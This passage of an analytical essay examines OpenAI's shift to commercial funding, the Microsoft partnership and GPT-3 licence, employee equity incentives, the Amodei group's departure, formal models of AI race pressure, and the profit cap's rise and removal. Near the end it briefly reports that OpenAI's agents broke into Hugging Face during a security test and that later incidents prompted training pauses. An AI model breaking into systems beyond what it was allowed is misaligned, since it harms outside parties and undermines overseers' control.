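A well-supported charity could have paid that $6 million or so once, but the figure leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. A model needing a hundred times as much computation would cost about $600 million at the same prices. A laboratory content to study other people's models could have stopped at this step, but OpenAI needed investors because it meant to keep building larger models, and its Charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge.

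The paperwork dealt with the second step fairly well. A later operating agreement, quoted in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, left OpenAI free to reinvest all its cash, so investors could not demand dividends. But Microsoft also sold OpenAI its computing power. Cash that OpenAI reinvested in larger models would go largely to Azure, so Microsoft would still receive much of the money as a supplier, even without dividends.

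OpenAI took the third step in June 2020, when it launched its "first commercial product" (OpenAI, 2020), an application programming interface (API) that let customers' software send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's machines and receive text back. By September it had attracted tens of thousands of applications for access. Eleven months before the launch, Brockman had presented licensing as the way to avoid building a product.

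OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, including its safety and policy work. Few small companies could afford to run so large a model themselves. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the interface, but could never recall a model it had published. In giving the first reason, OpenAI conceded that it needed products to earn returns. The third is a real safety advantage, and one that AI-risk writers had wanted since 2015. The launch served both the mission and commercial motives, so it is poor evidence that those motives had displaced the mission.

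The fourth step, that products shape research, had even less evidence behind it in 2020. OpenAI built GPT-3 first and then worked out how to sell it. An outsider could reasonably predict that paying customers would influence what researchers worked on next, but could not yet point to a case.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power then available to the company. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, amid resignations and accusations that it was putting product launches ahead of safety. The computing power may have gone to other research instead of products, so the episode does not show that serving customers was the cause. But it shows that the Charter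 and a public promise were not enough to guarantee safety researchers the computing power they had been counting on.

### Why employee equity was the largest gap

OpenAI designed its 2019 structure mainly to control investors and directors. Employees had also agreed to put the Charter first, but they held equity, so keeping that promise would cost them more money as the company became more valuable.

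An engineer with 0.05 per cent of the company would have a stake worth $500,000 at a valuation of $1 billion, ignoring dilution and the cap. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and the company lost a tenth of its value, she would lose $50,000. At $30 billion, a valuation that Musk mentioned in a March 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), her stake would be worth $15 million and the same delay would cost her $1.5 million. She may believe in the Charter as firmly as before, but she would lose thirty times as much money by acting on it. A director without equity would lose nothing in either case. The company's success would therefore widen the gap between the board's incentives and the staff's, and the rules that kept directors independent did nothing to close it.

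OpenAI also tried to strengthen its employees' commitment through pay, which Hao reported was tied partly to how well they had absorbed the Charter. This could help if it rewarded people for raising inconvenient objections. But the managers who would judge employees' understanding worked for the leaders who had approved the Microsoft deal. They could therefore conclude that an employee who thought a licence broke the Charter had failed to understand it.

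There is still a reasonable case for the equity. Without it, some researchers would have gone to Google and held shares in a company with no cap and no Charter. Offering larger salaries instead would have required even more cash from investors. Equity also does not entirely explain how people behave. According to *Empire of AI*, Doria's summary of Hao's book, staff rallied to Altman when the board dismissed him in November 2023 partly because they feared for their equity, but also because they were loyal to him and feared that the technical work would break up.

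### The GPT-3 licence and Musk's post

On 22 September 2020 the two companies announced, in different terms, that Microsoft had licensed GPT-3. Microsoft (2020) used the word "exclusively" in its headline and said it would build the model into its own products. OpenAI wrote only that it had "agreed to license GPT-3" and stressed that customers of its API would notice no change. Microsoft confirmed that OpenAI would keep offering GPT-3 and other models through the API.

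The exclusivity therefore had limits, and CNN (2020) reported that it was unclear how much of it Microsoft was getting. Most likely, other companies could send text to GPT-3 and use its output, while only Microsoft could take the model itself and adapt it. Microsoft also gained from other companies' use of GPT-3, because OpenAI hosted its API on Azure and would have to buy more computing from Microsoft as it added customers.

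Two days later, Musk wrote on Twitter: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." This was the most memorable wording of the complaint, and Twitter reached far more people than the forum threads of 2019. Other Twitter users agreed that the deal contradicted OpenAI's aim of making its work accessible to everyone.

The licence is weaker evidence of capture than the post suggests. OpenAI had said in July 2019 that it would license some of its technology to Microsoft, and GPT-3 was the kind of system it had meant. It may have agreed to this licence because it wanted the income and saw no conflict with its mission. A better test would be a decision where Microsoft's interests clearly diverged from the Charter, such as whether to release a model that OpenAI thought unsafe and Microsoft wanted to sell. The licence does show that Microsoft was gaining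 more exclusive rights. In 2019 OpenAI had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider but only its preferred commercial partner, and fourteen months later Microsoft had an exclusive licence as well.

CNN also recalled that Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, had said people need not see the control problem as imminent. An AI-risk writer would have found this discouraging, though Gates no longer ran the company and his opinion is weak evidence of what Nadella would do.

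Musk was an awkward person to make the accusation, since he had wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his own control. OpenAI's timeline says that he created a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. in September 2017, and that OpenAI rejected his terms because they would have given him unilateral control. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that his later lawsuit sought the removal of Altman and Brockman and more than $150 billion in damages, which he said he would give to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI called the suit a tactic to help his AI company, xAI.

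Musk had once wanted to control OpenAI himself, but he could still be right that Microsoft was gaining influence over it. His earlier wish for control does mean that his objection was partly about who would have power over the company, and he had not objected to private ownership as such.

### From too open to too closed

In 2015 AI-risk writers complained that OpenAI would give dangerous knowledge to anyone who wanted it. By 2020 a different group, Musk and many machine-learning researchers, was complaining that it shared too little. On LessWrong, Vaniver had welcomed OpenAI's loss of openness only a month before Musk attacked it.

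Musk had asked for more openness earlier that year. After Hao's article appeared, he called for more transparency at OpenAI and for regulation of advanced AI. Inverse quotes him as adding that his confidence in Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, "for safety is not high". He worried about both safety and secrecy, whereas Alexander had thought that more openness would make safety harder. Musk had not always been so firm about openness. He replied "Yup" to Sutskever's early email about not sharing the science, in an exchange OpenAI has published.

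Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 was a step backwards for people who wanted open research, but not much of a problem for those who feared a careless developer getting a copy of the model, since the number of companies holding it rose from one to two. That may be part of the reason AI-risk writers were slow to attack the licence. It was acceptable by their old standard, and to object, they first had to adopt a standard that also considered who benefited from the secrecy, not just how far the model spread.

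The two complaints can be combined. To tell whether a company keeps a model private for safety or for income, outsiders have to look at what else it does. Safety would not justify hiding its governance, its contracts or its safety research, which Bostrom had favored sharing. OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose Microsoft's cap or its right to approve major decisions, and keeping those secret did not protect anyone from a dangerous model.

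Musk repeated the charge in February 2023, after Microsoft had made a much larger investment. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling OpenAI "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". The profit cap, whatever its size, made "maximum-profit" inaccurate. "Controlled" was also a stronger claim than "captured", and so easier to deny.

### OpenAI's defence

Altman denied it the next month on a podcast with the journalist Kara Swisher, saying that most of what Musk had written was untrue and that "We're not controlled by Microsoft". He was right in the narrow sense that Microsoft could veto major decisions but could not run the company. But his answer did not address the older charge, because a company can be captured by an investor that cannot give it orders if it needs the investor's money badly enough to avoid decisions the investor would dislike.

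Brockman's answer in 2019, that OpenAI could license its technology but did not have to, fits the GPT-3 deal better. OpenAI kept its API, which gave it customers of its own. It therefore depended less on Microsoft for sales than if it had handed over the whole business, though it still depended on Microsoft just as much for computing.

The broader defence, which Irpan had come across in 2019, is that a laboratory without enough capital would have no influence over AGI. A former safety researcher at OpenAI later wrote that many people there thought who builds AI, and how, mattered much more than how soon it arrives. If Google was going to build AGI anyway, a well-funded competitor with a Charter might be worth some commercial compromise.

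This is a serious argument, and it explains why people who cared about safety could support the deal in good faith. But it assumes that OpenAI would still be free to use the influence it gained for the mission. If its decisions had come to follow its investors' interests, raising more money would increase the investors' influence on AGI but not the Charter's. The defence explains why OpenAI needed capital but does not answer the charge of capture. It is also a better argument for raising money in general than for taking most of it from the company that would supply the computers and sell the results.

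In court, OpenAI and Altman argued that they had never promised to remain a nonprofit permanently. This answers Musk's accusation that they broke a commitment, but the AI-risk critics' case never depended on such a promise, because a company can become too dependent on investors even if it was always free to seek them.

### Why Amodei's group left

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, some of whom had built GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in 2021. They were among the people who knew OpenAI best, so their departure would be the strongest early evidence of commercial capture if they had left because Microsoft's money had corrupted the company. Accounts of their reasons differ, and Amodei has rejected that explanation.

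Matuschak's notes on Anthropic, *Anthropic AI*, reproduce a 2021 Financial Times report linking the split to the Microsoft deal. Two people familiar with the split told the newspaper that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the $1 billion investment. That wording doesn't establish that the differences caused the split, and the account rests on only two anonymous sources. When OpenAI announced the departures in December 2020, it wrote that the group's new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. This polite description is also consistent with a disagreement about commercial work.

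More specific evidence emerged in April 2026 from Amodei's notes, which list his safety demands, starting with the promise to help a safer rival. According to Tech Brew, he learned as the Microsoft deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival. The June 2019 memo on Microsoft's approval rights, which came from OpenAI's own files, supports him that the veto existed. So one of the company's most senior researchers knew in 2019 about the flaw that outside critics could not see, and he stayed for almost another year and a half.

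That delay is one reason to doubt that the deal alone drove him out. During that time, his group finished GPT-3 and OpenAI began to sell it. In a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei denied that he had left over the Microsoft deal or because he disliked commercialisation. He had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal, but the real disagreement was about how an organisation should handle such things and whether one could trust its leaders. Daniela Amodei had given a milder explanation in March 2022, also in Matuschak's notes. She said they wanted to get the group together for a focused research bet on steerable, interpretable and reliable AI systems.

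Amodei was blunter in June 2026, when he asked in a Bloomberg interview why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't trust them", according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*. He has also said that his disagreements with OpenAI over safety were real, but that such disagreements are not enough to make someone leave. Business Today (2026) reports that he now feels at peace with the two companies going their own ways.

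Other evidence fits an explanation based on trust. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by Amodei, Sutskever and other staff as amounting to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Fortune (2025) cites Hao's *Empire of AI* on the Amodeis' criticism of Altman. The Fortune article is about a collection of complaints that two watchdog groups assembled from court filings, press reports and social media. These allegations come from people who had fallen out with Altman, and the collection adds few independent witnesses because it mostly repeats what journalists had already published.

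Amodei's own statements also call for some caution. By 2024 Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud computing, so it would have been awkward for him to say he had left OpenAI for taking money from a cloud company. By 2026 he was competing with Altman for customers and had an obvious interest in making him look untrustworthy. His notes give only his side, but they are better evidence of what bothered him in 2019 because he wrote them before he had a rival company to promote.

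The accounts can be reconciled. Amodei could accept an investment from Microsoft and still object to finding, as the deal closed, that Microsoft could block the safeguard he cared about most. The discovery would have damaged his trust in the people who negotiated the contract, so he could truthfully say that he left over trust and not over the deal. The most plausible reading is that the Microsoft deal contributed to the split through how Altman handled it. The former safety researcher adds that safety-minded staff had objected to several decisions that sped up AI development, and that these disputes contributed to many departures, though not directly to his own.

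If Amodei's group left OpenAI to escape commercial pressure, it did not succeed. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 to build its own general AI systems, and it too needed more and more computing power, investors and paying customers. In Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that it was difficult to balance safety with commercial pressure at his own company, which was not part of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

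## The charge of race pressure

Whatever its reasons for leaving OpenAI, Amodei's group started another well-funded laboratory trying to build very capable AI. AI-risk writers who worried about a race saw that alone as a problem. Race pressure comes from competition between companies, so it is a separate concern from commercial capture, which is about who influences one company's decisions. Even a laboratory with blameless owners may cut its safety work if it fears that a competitor will finish first.

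The complaint about race pressure is older than OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned it into a small mathematical model two years before Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI.

### A model of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, which is roughly how fast it could work if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

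Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A charity that wanted AI to go well and did not mind who built it would have an enmity of 0.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0, and the follower could win with any safety level below 0.5. Winning could be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while losing would be worth only (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.4, so the follower would undercut the leader. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.6, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting it. The leader's score is then 0.2, so the follower could win only with a safety level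 below 0.3. Winning would be worth less than 0.3 to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is

Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. In the example, that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the gap shrank to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. If the gap stayed at 0.3 but enmity rose to 1, it would be 70 per cent. With enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader could afford total safety. The follower loses in all these cases, but a follower close behind is enough to make the leader careless.

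To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
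| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes every race in the table more dangerous. More teams do too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five.

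Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams merge, build trust or agree on common aims. OpenAI later promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead, a commitment that would do all three.

These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model has one prize and one finish line, whereas real companies earn money from weaker systems on the way. In the model, fear of disaster can also restrain a team, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which that fear has no effect. If a company expects the same catastrophe whether it or its rival wins, it can't avoid it by losing, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision.

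### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither knows any capabilities and 67 per cent if both know everything. Teams that know they are almost level cut their precautions much further than teams that don't know where they stand, which choose precautions to suit an average race. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 resembled the case without information, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

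Rivals can learn from published research which approach works and how far the publishing team has got. Publishing also helps weaker teams catch up, as Bostrom argued in his later paper on openness. The objection that OpenAI was too open is therefore closely related to the objection that it was starting a race.

Secrecy is not always safer, though. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 do better when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

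OpenAI still informed its rivals after it began to publish less, because a company that keeps a model private reveals what is possible when it launches a product or announces a test score. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. Competitors could know a good deal about each other's progress while everyone else knows little about their safety work.

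### Hoffman's complaint of 2017

Ben Hoffman made the race argument against OpenAI two years before it had any investors. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that DeepMind, then widely regarded as the leading AI laboratory, could stop and check its work if it thought it was about to do something dangerous, as long as it was comfortably ahead. OpenAI had since become a credible close competitor, and Hoffman argued that this made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been on its own.

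His argument holds even if neither laboratory is reckless and both believe they are protecting the world. One skips some safety steps because it fears the other will release something dangerous first. The other notices the rush and hurries too, because it has more reason to trust itself than its rival.

But Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's research was relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he expected OpenAI to do harm by drawing money and attention away from people working on the long-term problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to four other AI-risk organisations combined. Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with many people in the field and found nobody who would say they personally thought OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

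OpenAI's founders had started from the opposite assumption. Altman's proposal to Musk, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* dates to 25 May 2015, took for granted that nobody could stop the technology. If that is right, a second laboratory protects the world against a monopoly. But if DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful, the second laboratory removed the main reason to expect caution. The disagreement was partly about whether Google could be trusted, which neither side could test.

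### What the money of 2019 added

OpenAI has said that, in the form Hoffman criticised, it could not afford to stay at the cutting edge for long. By Hoffman's reasoning, founding it might have done little lasting damage if nobody had financed it further, because it would have dropped out of the race when its money ran out. OpenAI LP and Microsoft's $1 billion allowed it to keep competing.

In the two-team example, suppose new funding raises the follower's capability from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 per cent. If further funding raises the former follower to 1.1, it leads by 0.3 and the chance falls back to 40 per cent. The effect of the money depends on whether it produces a close second or a clear leader. People who defended OpenAI's fundraising on safety grounds were counting on a clear leader that would use its lead for safety.

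The second addition was Microsoft, a large company that was anxious to catch Google, as Scott's email shows. Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into its search engine and other products that competed directly with Google's. A lead in research would then bring customers as well as prestige, and Google would have more to lose by waiting.

Third, OpenAI now had investors who would gain from speed, and in the model's terms, investors tend to raise enmity. The Charter described an organisation that would help a careful rival succeed, so its enmity towards such a rival should have been close to 0. A shareholder who receives nothing if the rival wins has much higher enmity.

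OpenAI thought its profit cap answered this charge. In early 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap was there so that the company would not be "incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

There is some theoretical support for the idea. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a profit-sharing promise to the 2013 model. Whoever wins gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes, so winning matters less. The promise multiplies enmity by

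(1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

where d is how little the firms value those causes, on the same scale as enmity. If they pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. Enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.28, and the leader in the original example, with its gap of 0.3, can afford total safety.

But Bova and colleagues designed their promise to take effect only when every competitor had signed it, and OpenAI acted alone in capping its investors' returns. Google's shareholders had no cap. OpenAI's investors also still gained from speed until they reached their cap.

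### ChatGPT, Bing and the cost in time

The race complaint reached a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following February, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine with OpenAI's help, and OpenAI planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's new statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat. He thought the statement was very good, but it did not apologise for what OpenAI had done so far or offer to stop.

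OpenAI's supporters could answer that chatbots, unlike oil, do no harm until they become much more capable. Alexander replied that they "burn timeline", using up the years left for learning to control AI. In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted human-like AI in about 2040 and superintelligence in about 2043, which gave alignment researchers (people working on how to make AI do what its makers intend) some twenty years. By the time he wrote, the forecast for superintelligence had moved to 2031, leaving eight. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and they would also have had reasons other than OpenAI for moving the date. But the complaint does not depend on the exact dates, because a harmless product can still shorten the time before a dangerous one if it attracts money and talent to the field.

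Alexander's charge differs slightly from Hoffman's. Hoffman argued that a close competitor makes the leader skip precautions, while Alexander argued that faster progress leaves less time for everyone, even if nobody skips anything. Ben Pace had already raised Alexander's concern on LessWrong in 2020. Competition makes both problems worse, so critics often treated them as one.

OpenAI answered that releasing weaker systems first would give people, governments and researchers time to adapt, and would avoid a situation with only one chance to get things right. Alexander pointed out that this argument does not support moving at full speed. A developer who wanted gradual adaptation would release one system, then wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI and Microsoft were about to release three in about half a year.

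### Who the critics blamed

In his essay, Alexander dated the damage to 2015. He wrote that people working on alignment in the early 2010s were mainly trying to avoid a race and were content to let DeepMind proceed slowly, until Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". He added that the remaining team kept challenging everyone to race after Musk left. He did not mention OpenAI LP or Microsoft's 2019 investment, and he discussed Microsoft only as the company behind Bing. He offered what he called total guesswork that OpenAI had given Microsoft a rough draft of GPT-4 and that Microsoft had skipped safety steps OpenAI would have taken.

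Some of his readers doubted the history. One asked who had been trying to avoid a race, since the chip maker Nvidia, the large technology companies and the universities certainly had not. Another doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and an early writer on AI as a threat to human survival, also blamed the founding. In 2021 he wrote that OpenAI's launch had wrecked humanity's chances and that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. He held the same view in 2025, when he told Ezra Klein's podcast, according to Big Think, that on the day of the launch he realised humanity probably would not survive. Because he traced the damage to 2015, he had little reason to change his verdict much over the profit cap or Microsoft's money. He has called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than that of its competitors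 and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him as adding that the law should treat them all alike.

Microsoft's part in the race drew more comment once its competition with Google was public. In February 2023 Nadella said that the new Bing would force Google to respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Yudkowsky quoted the remark the next month as a sign of how far the industry was from taking the danger seriously. One of Alexander's readers called Microsoft's taunting the biggest escalation in recent history, perhaps bigger than GPT-3. Both were reacting to Microsoft's conduct in 2023, which its 2019 partnership with OpenAI had made possible.

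In 2021, a forum writer discussing Yudkowsky's comments drew the clearest early link between Microsoft's money and the risk of a race. The writer listed what people might do if they took Yudkowsky seriously, including organising Microsoft's employees to stop the company from funding OpenAI and supplying its computing power. The writer did not recommend this, but asked why nobody else was recommending it.

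Others blamed the AI-risk movement itself. In the comments on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that ChatGPT had given people a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI. The reader cited a Peking University professor who had just urged China to go all in to beat the United States to AGI, and concluded that the AI safety community had created the race. The accusation has some basis, since OpenAI's founders and Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI, had acted partly out of concern about AI risk. But it treats Google's and Microsoft's commercial reasons for competing as secondary, which is hard to justify given how much money they had at stake.

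By these critics' reasoning, the race began when a second team entered in 2015, and none of them claimed that it began in 2019. They may have underestimated the importance of the later funding, since OpenAI probably could not have released ChatGPT while relying on donations.

### The case for scaling early

People who took the risk seriously also had reasons to build larger models quickly. Alexander set out three arguments that go further than the uranium comparison on LessWrong. He pieced them together from debates he had heard, without asking OpenAI.

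The first argument is about when to use a lead. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to study chatbots, but slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years with systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which would be more useful. The careful developers should therefore hurry now and stop only when that point is near.

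The second concerns computing power. Alexander imagined AI systems with an IQ of 200, which people might still control and learn from, and systems with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not. Researchers would want as much time as possible between the two. If developers find efficient methods early, further progress requires bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, an AI with an IQ of 200 might find those methods and improve itself before anyone noticed.

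The third argument is that the world will not act until an AI does something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

All three accept a loss of time now in return for more useful time later. On the Metaculus dates, hurrying would have lost twelve years. If it gained a two-year lead, each of those two years would have to be as useful as six of the lost ones. Alexander doubted that the lead would be even that long. Within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. Alignment researchers told him that existing systems already gave them enough work. The plan also required companies that were racing for customers to start behaving responsibly just when their products were most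 valuable.

One researcher told Alexander that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. That was around 2018, just before OpenAI LP was created, so the argument may have been good when OpenAI's leaders first relied on it but weaker by the time ChatGPT was released. Another safety researcher disagreed in the comments, pointing out that nobody yet understood how much older and smaller systems worked internally.

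Another defence is that someone else would have scaled up language models anyway. There is some evidence for this, since Google had trained BERT before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Competitors also matched OpenAI quickly, which suggests that several were capable of the work. But they had OpenAI's results to guide them, and Anthropic is not an independent case because its founders included people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. The evidence shows that large language models would have arrived without OpenAI, but not that they would have arrived as soon or with as much competition.

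Finally, a cautious leader might set an example. Alexander, though suspicious of OpenAI, welcomed its promises of independent audits and possible limits on growth in computing power, and hoped other laboratories would follow. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the researcher Andrew Critch argued that people were vilifying OpenAI too much. Its products and public statements made it easier to criticise than other laboratories, and he feared that attacking it would teach companies to be less forthright. His warning is fair, but companies can copy a leader's haste as easily as its caution, and the Bing launch came less than three months after ChatGPT's.

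In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the need to defend against other AI systems was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train more capable models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that racing "at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes. His argument is reasonable for any one company, but each new system also gives the company's competitors a reason to build a stronger defence.

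### Whether the laboratories can slow down

Critics and companies have both found it easier to favour slowing down together than alone. Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, wrote in *We're not ready* that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was less certain that a partial pause would be good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously. When the firms are level, both pause if their systems are only a little beyond what is known to be safe, but both race if they are far beyond it. Faster safety research and greater patience make pausing easier to sustain. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh implies that hidden capabilities make pausing harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, knowing more about a rival usually increased the danger, but firms that agree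 to go slowly presumably need that knowledge to check that the other is keeping its word.

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of what commercially funded laboratories will do. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That is close to the leader's position in the 2013 model, where the leader can take full precautions only if it is far ahead. OpenAI did pause. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, it suspended part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models, according to the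 Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also shelved a release planned for October. A company with investors and customers can therefore give up weeks of work and a product launch. But OpenAI stopped only after its own systems had misbehaved, and it began releasing its new flagship model within weeks of the two-week pause in August. Neither pause shows that it would slow down just to give safety researchers more time.

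In September Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the laboratories needed to pace themselves and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The heads of two competing companies were asking for restraint that they evidently did not expect to achieve separately, which supports the critics' account of race pressure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Evaluators could help by making capabilities harder to hide, but admitting them does not by itself slow development.

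## Which warnings about the board and its investors came true

Since 2019, OpenAI's board has fired and reinstated Altman, its investors have been freed from the profit cap, and a jury has rejected Musk's claims that the founders betrayed a charity. Readers can now check many of the early comments on OpenAI LP against what happened. It is easy to give pessimists too much credit in hindsight, though, because almost any old complaint about money now looks prophetic.

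A critic's warning counts as foresight only if the critic gave it before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, explained what would cause the problem, and made a claim that events could have proved wrong. Without the explanation, a critic would get credit for any bad outcome, whatever its cause. Reassurances should be judged the same way, because people who trusted the structure were also making predictions.

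| Statement | Mechanism named | What would have proved it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critics whose questions Irpan recorded, 2019: the cap could go from 100 to 1,000 | OpenAI had changed its structure once and could do so again | The cap stays at 100 or falls |
| The same critics: directors with financial stakes could take over the board | Their wealth | Directors without stakes keep control |
| jpaddison, 2019: Microsoft would get much of its money back | OpenAI's purchases of cloud computing | OpenAI spends little on Azure |
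| atlasunshrugged, 2019: safety might get fewer resources | Shareholders expect a return | Safety teams get what OpenAI promised them |
| Brockman, 2019: staff would keep OpenAI to its mission | They do the work and hold the keys to the technology | Staff cannot or do not restrain the leadership |
| Defender on LessWrong, probably 2020: the safeguards are adequate | The board controls decisions, and investors do not choose its members | Someone else reverses a major board decision |
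| Musk, 2020: Microsoft has captured OpenAI | None | Unclear |
| Forum writer, 2021: people could slow OpenAI by acting through Microsoft | Funding and computing power | Microsoft turns out to have no hold on OpenAI |

Musk's post fails the test because he named an investor but did not explain how it had captured OpenAI or what an independent OpenAI would have done differently.

jpaddison's guess passes easily. Besides the revenue that OpenAI had already brought Microsoft, it promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. atlasunshrugged's worry also passes. The best evidence for it is the computing power that the Superalignment team never received, though that does not confirm that shareholders were the reason.

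### How the cap rose and then disappeared

OpenAI predicted in 2019 that the cap would fall, and for new investors it did. But OpenAI could offer newcomers a lower multiple and still raise the limit for everyone. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change under which the cap of 100 would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. After n increases, the cap would be

100 × 1.2ⁿ,

which passes 1,000 at the thirteenth increase. If the first took effect in 2025, OpenAI would have reached the critics' figure in 2037.

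A cap that rises by 20 per cent a year mainly limits how fast an investment can grow, whereas a fixed cap limits the total an investor can ever receive. An investor who has just reached the rising cap loses nothing unless the stake then gains more than 20 per cent a year, and few very large companies grow faster than that for long. The rising cap would still have mattered if AGI multiplied OpenAI's value within a few years, which was the case Brockman used to defend it.

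Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would drop the cap and adopt "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI made this change in its October 2025 reorganisation.

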